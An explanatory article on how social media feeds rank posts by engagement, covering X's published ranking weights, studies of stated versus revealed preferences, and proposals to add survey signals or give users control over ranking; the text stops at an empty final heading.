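# Platform-controlled and user-controlled feeds as alternatives to ranking by engagement

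## How a feed chooses posts, and who decides what counts

A feed is the scrolling list of posts that a social media platform shows someone who opens the app. Every platform needs a rule for choosing posts because there are millions it could show and only a few fit on the screen. On most large platforms, software called a recommender system applies the rule. It predicts how the user will react to each post, and the company sets how much each predicted reaction counts. These reactions (clicks, likes, comments, shares and seconds spent watching) are called engagement, and a feed that orders posts mainly by them ranks by engagement.

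Critics of this design have proposed two changes. A company can keep control of the ranking but also count other things, such as whether people say a post was worth their time. Or it can let users choose what counts, or let them pick a person or service to choose for them. Either change can be made without the other, though public argument tends to treat them as a single reform.

### From millions of posts to a few dozen

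*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes four stages in how a feed chooses posts: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. *Recommender Systems 101* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) lists the same four. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical paper on how feeds affect who people are, borrows its description from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. Display, when the app lays out the chosen posts on a screen, is a fifth stage.

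Moderation covers everything on the platform and removes whatever breaks the rules. Far too many posts remain to examine closely, so candidate retrieval (the more common engineering name for candidate generation) makes a fast, rough cut. At YouTube, this step narrows billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. Brown gives about 500 as a typical pool size. The step must use little computation because it runs over an enormous collection while the user waits.

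Scoring uses the most computing power. For each post in the pool, software makes several predictions about how the viewer would respond, and a formula known as the value model multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. The total is the post's score, and the scores determine the order of the posts. Re-ranking then adjusts that order for reasons that individual scores can't capture, mostly how the posts work as a group. For example, few people want to see ten posts in a row from one account, even if those ten have the highest scores.

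In August 2026, the social network X published the code behind its "For You" feed, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* for the German technology site ComputerBase. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, traces how it handles a single request. A few thousand candidate posts come in from several sources, including recent posts by accounts the user follows and posts by strangers that a model matches to the user's past behaviour. In notes to a release from May, X (2026) says one model ranks both groups together.

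After scoring posts, X adjusts their ranking. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with a floor of 25%. The gap above the floor halves each time, so a fourth post needs nearly three times the raw score of another author's first post to match it. Posts by accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts by accounts the user follows. One post by a little-known author can be moved up to around fifteenth place. A final reordering balances score against variety, using a setting that X has put at 0.65, where 1 would mean that only score matters.

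X keeps fifty posts after ranking but shows the user only 35. It keeps the other fifteen because it then runs another round of moderation and expects to remove some posts. X skips 26 of the checks in that round when the user follows the author, so a post can reach the author's followers and nobody else. At the display stage, the software may move posts so that advertisements appear next to suitable ones. It also puts suggestions of accounts to follow in the sixth slot and any survey in the twelfth.

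The textbook order is a simplification, since X moderates late as well as early, but each stage does depend on the one before it. That matters for any scheme to give users more say, because someone who controls only the re-ranking can reorder the posts that the company's software retrieved but can't add a post that the retrieval step left out.

### Why every feed has to choose

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) describe how feeds choose posts as allocation, which they define as filling slots with objects. They prefer this term to the common description of platforms as "amplifying" some posts, which implies that posts have a natural level of reach that the company increases. A slot is anything finite, such as the third position in a feed, and an object is anything that could occupy it. An allocator takes all possible allocations, predicts the effects of each, values those effects,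 and carries out the most valuable ones.

Describing a feed as an allocator draws attention to the posts it leaves out. With 3,500 candidates and 35 places, one post in a hundred gets in, and each promotion pushes another post out. Every setting of the software favours some posts over others. A chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, also allocates places, but it needs no predictions. It favours people who post often and people who posted just now.

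Ovadya and Thorburn add that the feed is followed by a second allocator, the person scrolling, who decides what to read and what to skip. They call this arrangement, in which the recommender fixes the options and the person picks among them, partial delegation. The argument over user control is about how far this delegation goes and on whose terms.

### What a feed can count

The vocabulary for signals comes largely from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a daylong workshop of 18 people, most of them with experience inside large platforms. The paper uses "engagement" to mean any action a user takes on an item. Engagement is plentiful, and platforms can collect it without asking users anything, but it is ambiguous. When someone likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, the like could be for the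 ceremony, the singer or the dress.

A quality score rates the post itself and is the same for every viewer. Examples include scores for toxicity, spam and informativeness, and scores based on a post's history, such as whether the account copied it from elsewhere. These scores come from paid raters, software trained on human labels, or fixed rules. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice".

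In an item-level survey, a platform asks a user about one post, for example whether it was worth their time or whether they would like more like it. The platform shows these surveys to a small random sample, so the answers are sparse, but they avoid a distortion in engagement data, most of which comes from a minority of heavy users. To use the answers in ranking, a company trains a model on them to predict how everyone else would have answered. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already running surveys of this kind.

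User-level surveys ask about the whole experience instead. Meta's survey asked people whether they had encountered things such as bullying, nudity and misinformation in the previous seven days. The answers cover a week rather than a particular post, so companies can't easily use them to score posts and mostly use them to judge whether a change to the feed helped.

The last kind is the user control, a setting or button that directly changes what the user will be shown, such as "follow," "mute this word," "see less of this," "block," or "switch to chronological." Cunningham and colleagues exclude the like button because they see a like as a social act, visible to others, that changes the feed only indirectly. The distinction between controls and other signals isn't always clear, though. Platforms have used the words "see more" and "see less" on both controls and surveys, and users can hardly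 be expected to know which one they are looking at.

In Lawfare, authors including Instagram policy staff write that feeds also consider a post's age and metadata, alongside survey responses and engagement. They object to the idea that platforms look at engagement alone.

Retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, is not on this list because it describes a person's behaviour over weeks rather than a single post. Companies still pursue it, which causes confusion over what a platform "maximises". Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels: the company's headline goals; team goals, measured over six to twelve months by comparing users with a holdout group kept on the older version; the one- or two-week tests that decide whether a feature launches; and the terms in the ranking formula. A company can truthfully say its goal is long-term retention while its formula consists mostly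 of predicted clicks and comments.

### How many signals, and whose weights

How many kinds of signal a feed counts is a separate question from who sets their weights.

Under central allocation, the platform decides what counts in ranking and applies that decision to everyone. People still see different feeds because the predictions differ, but the weights reflect the company's judgment of what a good feed is. Under user-proximate allocation, each user decides what counts in their own feed or chooses a person or service to decide. Either kind of allocation can be used with a simple or elaborate feed.

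| | The platform sets the weights | The user, or someone the user picks, sets them |
|---|---|---|
| **One main signal** | YouTube before 2012, when it ranked for clicks | A Twitter user who switched to the newest-first feed |
| **Many signals** | YouTube by 2021, with clicks, watch time, quality labels and predicted survey answers | A Bluesky user who subscribes to an outsider's feed that mixes topic, likes and recency |

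YouTube has changed what its feed counts several times, but the company has always made that decision itself. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it added watch time to clicks in 2012 and later added survey predictions and labels for sensationalist and authoritative videos. On Bluesky, a social network, outsiders can build feeds for others to subscribe to, so the definition of user control has to include control by someone the user picks. Few people want to tune a dozen weights by hand, and choosing a builder spares them from doing so. Such third-party services are called middleware.

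Chronological feeds show the difference between platform control and user control most clearly, because either the platform or the user can choose the same feed. From 2016, Twitter assigned a group of users to a chronological feed as a long-term holdout. Another user who picked the chronological setting might have seen much the same posts in much the same order. An experiment that assigns people to a chronological feed therefore changes the signals but leaves control with the platform, so its results are weak evidence about what happens when people choose for themselves.

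Real products can combine platform and user control. A mute button on a centrally ranked feed gives the user a definite power over one word or account, but the company still sets the weight of everything else, so this is best described as central allocation with some user control. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) stresses the difference between having control and feeling in control. It cites research in which controls that did nothing raised users' satisfaction, and other work in which users failed to notice large effects from controls that worked. A user's sense of being in charge is therefore poor evidence of whether they have control. Publishing a feed's code doesn't give users control either. X's published code lets anyone inspect the weights, and a product executive told reporters that the company wants people to audit and criticise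 them, but a reader who dislikes a weight cannot change it in their own feed on X.

### Capturing attention and supporting it

Whether a feed is good for the people using it is a separate question, and it helps to distinguish between capturing attention and supporting it. A feed captures attention when it holds people in ways they would not endorse on reflection, and supports attention when it helps them attend to what they would endorse. Time spent doesn't distinguish the two, because people can spend an hour on a feed in either case.

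Brown takes the idea of endorsement from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. People have first-order desires, which they find themselves with, and second-order desires about which of those to act on. Someone may want to open one more clip and also wish they didn't want to. Brown argues that current feeds frustrate second-order desires because they learn from behaviour, which mostly reveals first-order ones. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes evidence of such a gap, from a study in which X's feed treated users' outrage as interest and showed them more of what provoked it.

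Some philosophers treat directing one's attention well as a moral skill, in many ways like a manual trade. A person can fail at it by attending to the wrong thing, or to the right thing too little, in the wrong spirit or for a bad reason. People learn it through practice and correction from others, and their tools shape it for better or worse, as satellite navigation shapes a driver's sense of direction. On this view, a feed could show someone excellent posts without that person directing their own attention well. Suppose a man keeps up with a depressed friend only because her posts appear at the top of his feed. If he forgets about her when the ranking changes, he was not really looking after the friendship.

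That sets a higher standard for support than good recommendations alone, and it gives a reason to care about who sets the weights even if the company would set them well. This argument should be treated cautiously for now, because the evidence that relying on feeds erodes the skill is indirect. It comes from studies of distraction and of people who supervise automated machines such as cars. People also routinely take advice from friends and critics without losing the ability to judge, provided they stay alert to whether the advice is good.

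What people would endorse on reflection is difficult to observe. Ovadya and Thorburn concede that rankings of this sort can only use measurable stand-ins for the qualities people care about, and that some of those qualities may have no true value to check the stand-ins against. Surveys come closest to asking people directly, but they are unreliable. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" draw noticeably different answers, and that it is hard to get anything but fours and fives on five-point scales. One platform put the typical correlation between its predicted survey answers and the real ones at about 0.2, which means the predictions account for around 4% of the variation.

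Better surveys would not fully answer the objection, because some preferences do not exist until somebody asks. Brown, citing psychological work, imagines a lawyer who does not realize she wants to paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. If reflection partly creates the preference, a company that claims to rank by what users would endorse may be claiming to know a preference that does not exist yet.

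Still, the difficulty is greater in some cases than in others. If someone sets a limit on evening scrolling and exceeds it most nights, that is fair evidence of capture, and recognising it doesn't require a theory of the true self. The problem also arises when users control the feed, because choosing a setting is itself behaviour and may not reflect what they would stand by. Stray and colleagues give the example of someone with an eating disorder who asks to see dieting videos. Granting the request respects the user's control over the feed but may worsen the illness.

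## Ranking by predicted engagement, and what it misses

In symbols, the value model gives each post this score:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_{a} w_a\,p_a(u,i)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $i$ is the post, and $a$ is an action such as a like or a comment. $w_a$ is the weight of the action, and $p_a(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that this user will take it on this post.

Suppose a platform has three posts to rank and counts two actions, giving a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10.

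| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a quarrel | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90 |
| B, a friend's news | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 |
| C, an explainer | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18 |

The viewer is twice as likely to like the friend's news as the quarrel, but the quarrel ranks first because nearly nine tenths of its score comes from the chance of a comment. The two posts would tie at 0.26 if the comment weight were 2, and the friend's news would lead at any lower weight and trail at any higher one. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting quarrels at the top. Someone may have chosen 10 because a comment takes more effort than a like and so seemed to show more interest.

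The explainer ranks last under every pair of positive weights because the viewer is less likely to like it, and less likely to comment on it, than either of the other posts. It might have saved the viewer from an expensive mistake with a mortgage, but the formula has no term for that. The company can't fix this omission by changing the weights and would have to find something else to measure.

### The formula X publishes

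X is the only large network that publishes the weights it uses to rank posts. In April 2023, when it was still Twitter, its formula used ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that predicted negative feedback, such as marking a tweet "not interested", had a high weight. The institute considered this good for users because they could improve their feeds by spending a little time giving such feedback.

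X published code again in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). X's notes described the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported researchers' complaint that the code was of little use to anyone trying to understand how X works. The August release included the weights, which addressed part of that complaint. Antipov (2026) set them out in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* for the Russian site SecurityLab.

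| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending the post by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening the post | 0.4 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking the post "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

JOPR counts about sixty predictions for each post, including how many seconds the viewer will spend on it. Each predicted second adds 0.004 to the post's score, so 125 seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, X compresses the score into a narrow range just above zero, which keeps the post below all posts with positive totals.

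X's formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, and doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. The weight for a report is 468 times the weight for a like, which led people who read the code to claim that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a note correcting this the day after the release. According to the note, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so for a typical post the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds (468 divided by 1,000).

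The same reasoning applies to the positive weights. People rarely copy links, so the term needs a large weight to affect the total, and the weight of 20 is weaker evidence than it appears that X values link-copying highly. We have to consider weight and probability together to see what a formula rewards.

In August, X weighted replies ten times as heavily as likes, as in the example above. On those two actions alone, X's formula would also have put the quarrel first, at 0.45 against 0.25 for the friend's news. But JOPR found that X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 when the post is original and the viewer and author follow each other. This puts the friend's news first, at 0.70. If the quarrel comes from a stranger, X's discount for accounts the viewer doesn't follow cuts its score to 0.34, about half the score of the friend's news.

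The exception still works through replies, however. A friend's photograph that the viewer would enjoy in silence gains almost nothing from it.

X keeps adjusting the weights. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of AI, follows the "not interested" weight from −43.2 in August through four changes to −55.72 around the start of December. Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling all of them would leave the order of posts unchanged. The penalty grew by 29%, but the weight of a like grew by 42%, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 likes to 79.

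Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies, which the reply weight encourages. According to X's description of the label, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post". Mick could not confirm that X has turned the rule on, because one switch isn't in the public code. If it has, predicted replies no longer always count in a post's favour. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that Musk said X is developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, though the effect on feeds is uncertain.

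### What a company maximises

Ranking formulas combine many terms, although critics often say that platforms optimise a single metric. X's formula has about sixty predictions, and according to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking algorithms often have hundreds of extra terms and adjustments for context. In 2021, for example, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to move political posts up, but continued to do so for other posts. The critics' description is closer to the truth about what the company wants from the formula, and the typical measures at each of the four levels of objective help to show why.

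| Level | What it decides | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | What the whole company or a large team aims for | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Holdout goal | Whether a team's work over six to twelve months paid off | Differences in daily users, views or quality between users who got the changes and a holdout that did not |
| Launch test | Whether one feature goes out to everyone | Differences in clicks, views or quality over one or two weeks |
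| Ranking weight | Which post goes above which | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

The company has several top-level goals, but growth in the number of people who keep coming back tends to dominate. No single post determines that growth, so the company has to reward things it can predict for each post and hope that they add up to retention.

Finding weights that increase retention is hard. Experiments give reliable answers, but each has to be large and run for a long time, and even two possible settings for each of sixty weights make more than a billion billion combinations. Past data on users are easier to get and more precise, but they mix the effect of the posts with differences between the people who saw them. People who comment a lot may be the kind of people who return every day anyway, and giving comments more weight won't make others do the same. Cunningham and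 colleagues report no consensus on how to solve this, so the weights in a working feed depend partly on judgment. The paper gives rules of thumb from workshop participants, who thought that longer, more effortful and more deliberate actions did most for retention. By these rules, writing a long comment would get more weight than writing a short one, and bookmarking an event or registering for it would also get a lot of weight.

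The levels can also conflict, as YouTube discovered when it added watch time to its ranking in 2012. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. If YouTube had judged the change by two weeks of clicks in a launch test, it would have rejected it.

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, present two explanations for why YouTube switched from ranking by clicks to ranking by watch time. The first is that ranking by clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, whereas people seldom keep watching a video that doesn't match its title. The second is that longer viewing makes room for more advertisements, and YouTube was then trying to make its advertising business work at scale. Both explanations can be true. Watch time is still a measure of engagement, and researchers disagree about whether it tracks satisfaction or favours videos that people keep watching and later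 wish they had turned off.

### What Twitter's ranking promoted

Companies have known for years that people sometimes engage with content they don't like. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Cunningham and colleagues quote this passage, and also cite a study which found that people shared posts about the political side they oppose about twice as often as posts about their own.

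Such patterns don't show that ranking is the cause. A feed may be full of hostile posts because its owner follows hostile accounts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) designed an audit of Twitter to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of whom users follow. The paper appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025.

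The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them, while covering the screen so that they couldn't read the tweets yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets, shuffled together, and reported which emotions each tweet's author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated how partisan the tweet was and whether it attacked the other side. Because each person's ranked tweets were compared with their own chronological tweets, differences in whom people follow could not explain the results.

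The ranked tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings of the chronological tweets were spread. If those ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about two thirds of the chronological ones. The ranked tweets were also sadder (by 0.22) and more anxious (by 0.23). The political tweets among them were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24. After reading the ranked political tweets, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). The researchers also had the language model GPT-4 answer the questions about the tweets themselves, and the results were broadly similar.

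Milli and colleagues expected the ranked tweets to leave people happier and less angry, because they thought a company testing for retention would end up promoting things that feel good. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more of the other three emotions, including anger. Twitter's ranking seems to have favoured strong feeling in general, which doesn't fit the simplest account, that engagement ranking just makes people miserable.

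The most relevant result for the value model is that participants, when asked what they wanted, did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had chosen for them. Cunningham and colleagues, citing an early version of the audit, report that participants rated these tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than political tweets from the chronological feed. The result covers only political tweets, so it is not evidence that people disliked the ranked feed as a whole. Participants also judged tweets one at a time in a paid survey, which is more deliberate than ordinary scrolling. Twitter has since replaced the ranking system that Milli and colleagues tested.

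The study behind Stanford HAI's account of outrage on X suggests how ranking by engagement might produce this result. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 X users about their values, using a standard list of 19, including humility and hedonism. They then compared the values expressed in each user's "For You" feed with those in the feed of accounts the user follows. X was more likely to promote a post into "For You" if it clashed with the user's values than if it matched them.

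The researchers trace this to replies. People tend to like posts they agree with, but they often reply to object. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but appeared to carry far more weight than their share, according to Slashdot's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). In Fast Company Middle East, the researchers add that the effect was stronger for Democrats, which they attribute to Democrats objecting more to the posts they replied to.

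X's published weights show how a small share of actions could have a large effect. If 6.8% of someone's interactions were replies and the rest were likes, replies would account for about 42% of the weighted total under the August weights. This is only an illustration, since users also do other things and X has changed its weights repeatedly. But it shows that the ambiguity of replies is more than a minor flaw in a formula that relies on them so heavily.

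### Two models of the gap

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to explain why people might spend time on things they don't value. In the model, the platform wants only to make its users happy, but it has only their behaviour to go on. The problem is that users have both impulsive preferences, which concern only the next item, and considered preferences, which depend on whether the time is well spent. When an item appeals to impulse, the person consumes it whatever their considered view. Considered preferences determine what the person does only at other moments, such as when nothing on the screen is tempting or when they are choosing whether to open the app.

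A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how more tempting posts can lead a user to quit. Suppose a woman gets 3 units of value from her friends' news each time she opens an app, but loses half a unit for each item she scrolls through because she would rather spend that time elsewhere. After each item, there is some chance that she is tempted to view another. If that chance is 0.5, she sees two items on average and gains 2 units overall. If the company finds more tempting posts and the chance rises to 0.8, she sees five items on average and gains only half a unit. At 0.9, she sees ten and loses 2 units per visit, so when she thinks it over, she deletes the app.

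Engagement on the company's charts would climb as the number of items rose from two to five to ten, then drop to zero. In their full model, Kleinberg and his co-authors derive both long sessions that users get little from and engagement gains that continue until people abruptly quit. They also show that engagement and happiness can rise together. If the company had found better news from the woman's friends, she would have gained from each visit and had reason to visit more often. Whether higher engagement is good for users depends on what the company changed to get it, and the engagement figures alone don't show which kind of change it was.

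Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* without assuming any weakness of will. Users in their model always choose what they value most at that moment. The problem arises because a click counts the same whether the person valued the item a little or enormously.

In their model, a platform shows two items at each visit, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to everybody. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small fraction $p$ of people and −1 to the rest, so that their average value across everyone is zero. If 5% of people are fans, a niche item is worth 19 to each of them. Taking neither is worth zero on average, and random variation in taste affects every choice.

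A platform that shows two popular items gets a user to take something on about 84% of visits. If it replaces one of them with a niche item, that figure drops to roughly 76% for users who aren't fans of the niche item. Fans almost always take the niche item, but if they make up 5% of users, even a rise from 84% to 100% among them can't make up for the loss among the other 95%. Besbes and colleagues prove that when fans are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items to anyone, which means it never finds out who the fans are.

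Their alternative is to begin with one item of each type, watch what the user picks, and return to popular items if the choices suggest that this person isn't a fan. How much engagement the company loses depends on how much it values future visits. A company that values only the current visit loses 10.6% of engagement and raises the value users receive by 29.3%. If it counts each visit as worth 99% of the one before, it loses only 0.12% of engagement and raises user value by 53.4%, because the experimenting ends soon and the fans keep benefiting.

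That trade-off is so favorable largely because the model assumes that the rarer a niche item's fans are, the more they love it. When only 1% of people are fans, each values the item 99 times as much as a popular one. The average benefit across all users therefore stays near one unit per visit, however few fans there are. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with less convenient distributions of taste, in which the platform didn't know the values in advance, and still found large gains in value for small losses in engagement. The model can't establish how many real people have a hidden passion that their feed never tests for.

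The two models imply different remedies. In the model by Besbes and colleagues, behaviour is accurate but incomplete evidence of what users value, and a company can do much better by experimenting with what it shows, without asking users anything. In the three-post example, this might lead the company to rank the explainer higher if some viewers turn out to be keen readers of explainers. In the model by Kleinberg and his co-authors, behaviour is misleading, so more of the same data won't help and the company needs some other evidence of what people value.

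### Ten coins and a minute of scrolling

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to observe both kinds of preference in the same people. They gave young American adults one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts, reacting as they naturally would. The number of reactions to each type of post measured revealed preference, meaning what a person's behaviour suggests they want. To measure stated preference, the researchers then showed participants eight different posts of the same types and asked them to divide ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed.

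Participants gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, as judged mostly by the rating service NewsGuard, but in the minute of scrolling they reacted to posts from low-quality sources about as often as to those from high-quality ones. One participant recalled liking a conspiracy post once and then being shown a great many more.

The researchers then interviewed 20 participants, aged 19 to 24, and had each of them build a feed from 15 posts for one of three imaginary people: an activist, a free thinker or a young conservative. Afterwards, the participants compared their feeds with one that ranked the same posts by total engagement. Feeds assembled at random were closer to the engagement ranking than the participants' feeds were.

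These results don't show how common the gap is. Kim and colleagues left out the four people who had no gap, because they wanted to learn how people with one make sense of it, so the remaining averages were bound to lean toward a gap. The tasks also differed in more than the preference they measured. A one-minute timer and instructions to react instinctively encourage impulse, while dividing up coins encourages reflection. This difference was presumably meant to resemble the one between scrolling and thinking about one's scrolling, but the researchers built it into the tasks. The engagement ranking used totals from the original Facebook posts and did not predict what each viewer would engage with, so it was cruder than the ranking in a real feed.

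The interviews are more useful as evidence of the reasons people give. Participants wanted trustworthy and varied posts, but they also wanted the imaginary person to find the feed relevant and entertaining. They did not have to choose between a feed designed only for engagement and one designed only for trustworthiness and variety, and they mostly built something in between.

### The case for counting engagement

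Engagement ranking brings people back. Several platforms have kept groups of users on chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to return. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent experiment, which likewise found that moving people on X from a chronological to an algorithmic feed increased their engagement.

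Retention is better evidence of value than a click is. People decide whether to open an app when they aren't already looking at its most tempting post, and they have plenty of other apps to choose from. Milli and colleagues mention a proposal to infer people's more reflective preferences from the timing of their return visits. If a feed gave people nothing they cared about, many of them would probably stop using it.

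This argument has limits. In the model with impulsive users, people keep returning as long as the feed leaves them no worse off overall, so retention can stay healthy even when the feed has lost most of the value it once gave them. Some return visits are also habit. The comparison with chronological feeds doesn't isolate the effect of predicted engagement, because the ranked feeds in those experiments also used many other terms, including quality scores. The experiments support ranking as companies practise it, but not all of the benefit can be attributed to the engagement terms.

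A more practical advantage of engagement is its volume, because a personal feed needs data about each person. A company that dropped engagement entirely would have only sparse surveys to go on and would know very little about most of its users. Gamba and colleagues add that behaviour avoids a problem with rating scales, where one person's three stars may be another's five. Engagement data also include signs of displeasure, although most people who dislike a post just scroll on. X's formula gives its largest weights to reports, mutes and "not interested", which users choose when they are almost explicitly rejecting a post.

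What people say they want can also be misleading. Participants in an experiment give up nothing when they hand out coins, and giving them to a science journal feels better than giving them to gossip. Kim and colleagues asked participants to design for an imaginary person partly to reduce the pull towards respectable answers. Someone who always asks for science but scrolls past it every evening may have a feed that captures their attention, or may just like the idea of being a person who reads science, and we can't tell which from their clicks or survey answers.

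Ranking by stated preference might have side effects of its own. Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the tweets each participant said they valued most. It had less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, but it may also have shown people more tweets that agreed with their politics. Kim and colleagues found no such narrowing. The feeds their young adult participants arranged mixed political views about as much as the engagement ranking did. The Twitter result deserves more weight because its participants rated tweets from their own timelines, whereas the young adults arranged a deliberately balanced set of posts for a fictional person.

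## Adding other signals while the platform keeps control

A company can respond to the gaps in engagement data without giving users any control. It keeps the value model and adds terms for other signals, such as survey answers, complaints or ratings of the post itself. Large platforms have done this for years. More recently, outside researchers have changed people's real feeds to test what effects other terms might have.

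### From a survey answer to a term in the score

The models that predict survey answers draw on what a company knows about each post, the person who answered and how others engaged with the post. To use a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" in ranking, the company multiplies the predicted chance of a yes by a weight and adds it to the score:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_{a} w_a\,p_a(u,i)+v\,s(u,i)+q\,Q(i)$$

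The sum is the engagement formula from before. $s(u,i)$ is the predicted chance that user $u$ would call post $i$ worth their time, and $v$ is its weight. $Q(i)$ is a quality score that is the same for every viewer, and $q$ is its weight.

Suppose the model predicts a 0.20 chance that the viewer would call the quarrel from the earlier example worth their time, 0.60 for the friend's news and 0.80 for the explainer. This example leaves out the quality score for now.

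| Weight on the survey term | A, a quarrel | B, a friend's news | C, an explainer | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.18 | A, B, C |
| 1.1 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.06 | B, A, C |
| 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.34 | 1.30 | B, C, A |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.70 | 1.78 | C, B, A |

The friend's news passes the quarrel once the survey's weight exceeds 1. The explainer passes the quarrel above 1.2 and passes the friend's news above 1.6. No positive weights on likes and comments could move the explainer out of last place, so the survey adds information that the formula lacked. But the order still depends on the survey's weight, whoever sets it. A company that gives the survey a weight of 0.5 can truthfully say that it counts what people find worth their time, even though the order in this example doesn't change.

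Real predictions are also much closer together than the ones in this example. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. If half of all answers are yes and the model's probabilities are accurate on average, about two thirds of that platform's predictions fall between 0.40 and 0.60. If we shrink the gaps in the example to a quarter of their size, so that the predictions are 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60, the three thresholds rise to 4, 4.8 and 6.4. A company with a weak predictor has to give it a large weight before it affects the feed much.

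A weak predictor can still improve the selection of posts overall. Under the same assumptions, if the company showed only the 10% of posts with the highest predictions, people would call about 68% of them worth their time, compared with 50% of posts picked at random. The predictor would still be wrong about many individual posts, and its accuracy might vary by subject. Several platforms at the workshop had found that the same model performed differently on, for example, cats and politics, so they might need to collect extra answers on subjects where it did badly.

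The public evidence that survey terms improve a feed is thin. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Multiple platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey predictors correlated with long-term retention, though others didn't. In their 2025 journal article *Ranking by engagement and non-engagement signals*, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this point. A correlation also doesn't show that people return because of the survey term.

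### Choosing the question

A survey's wording affects the feed, as does the weight given to its answers. Workshop participants had often found that asking users whether a post angers them gets different answers from asking whether it would anger others. A company that demotes posts based on the second question is relying on users' guesses about how other people would react.

A different problem with asking whether a post was "worth your time" is that most posts people bother to read meet that low standard, so the question does little to separate the somewhat worthwhile from the very worthwhile. YouTube has used a five-point scale, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", whose four favourable options give people more ways to distinguish among videos they liked.

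Companies also choose questions based on what the answers will let them do. Multiple platforms had tried different wordings to find one whose answers matched their existing quality measures. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a company can look for an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. People were presumably still giving their real opinions, but a company that keeps only the questions whose answers agree with its existing policy can't cite those answers as independent support for the policy.

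### Complaints and quality scores

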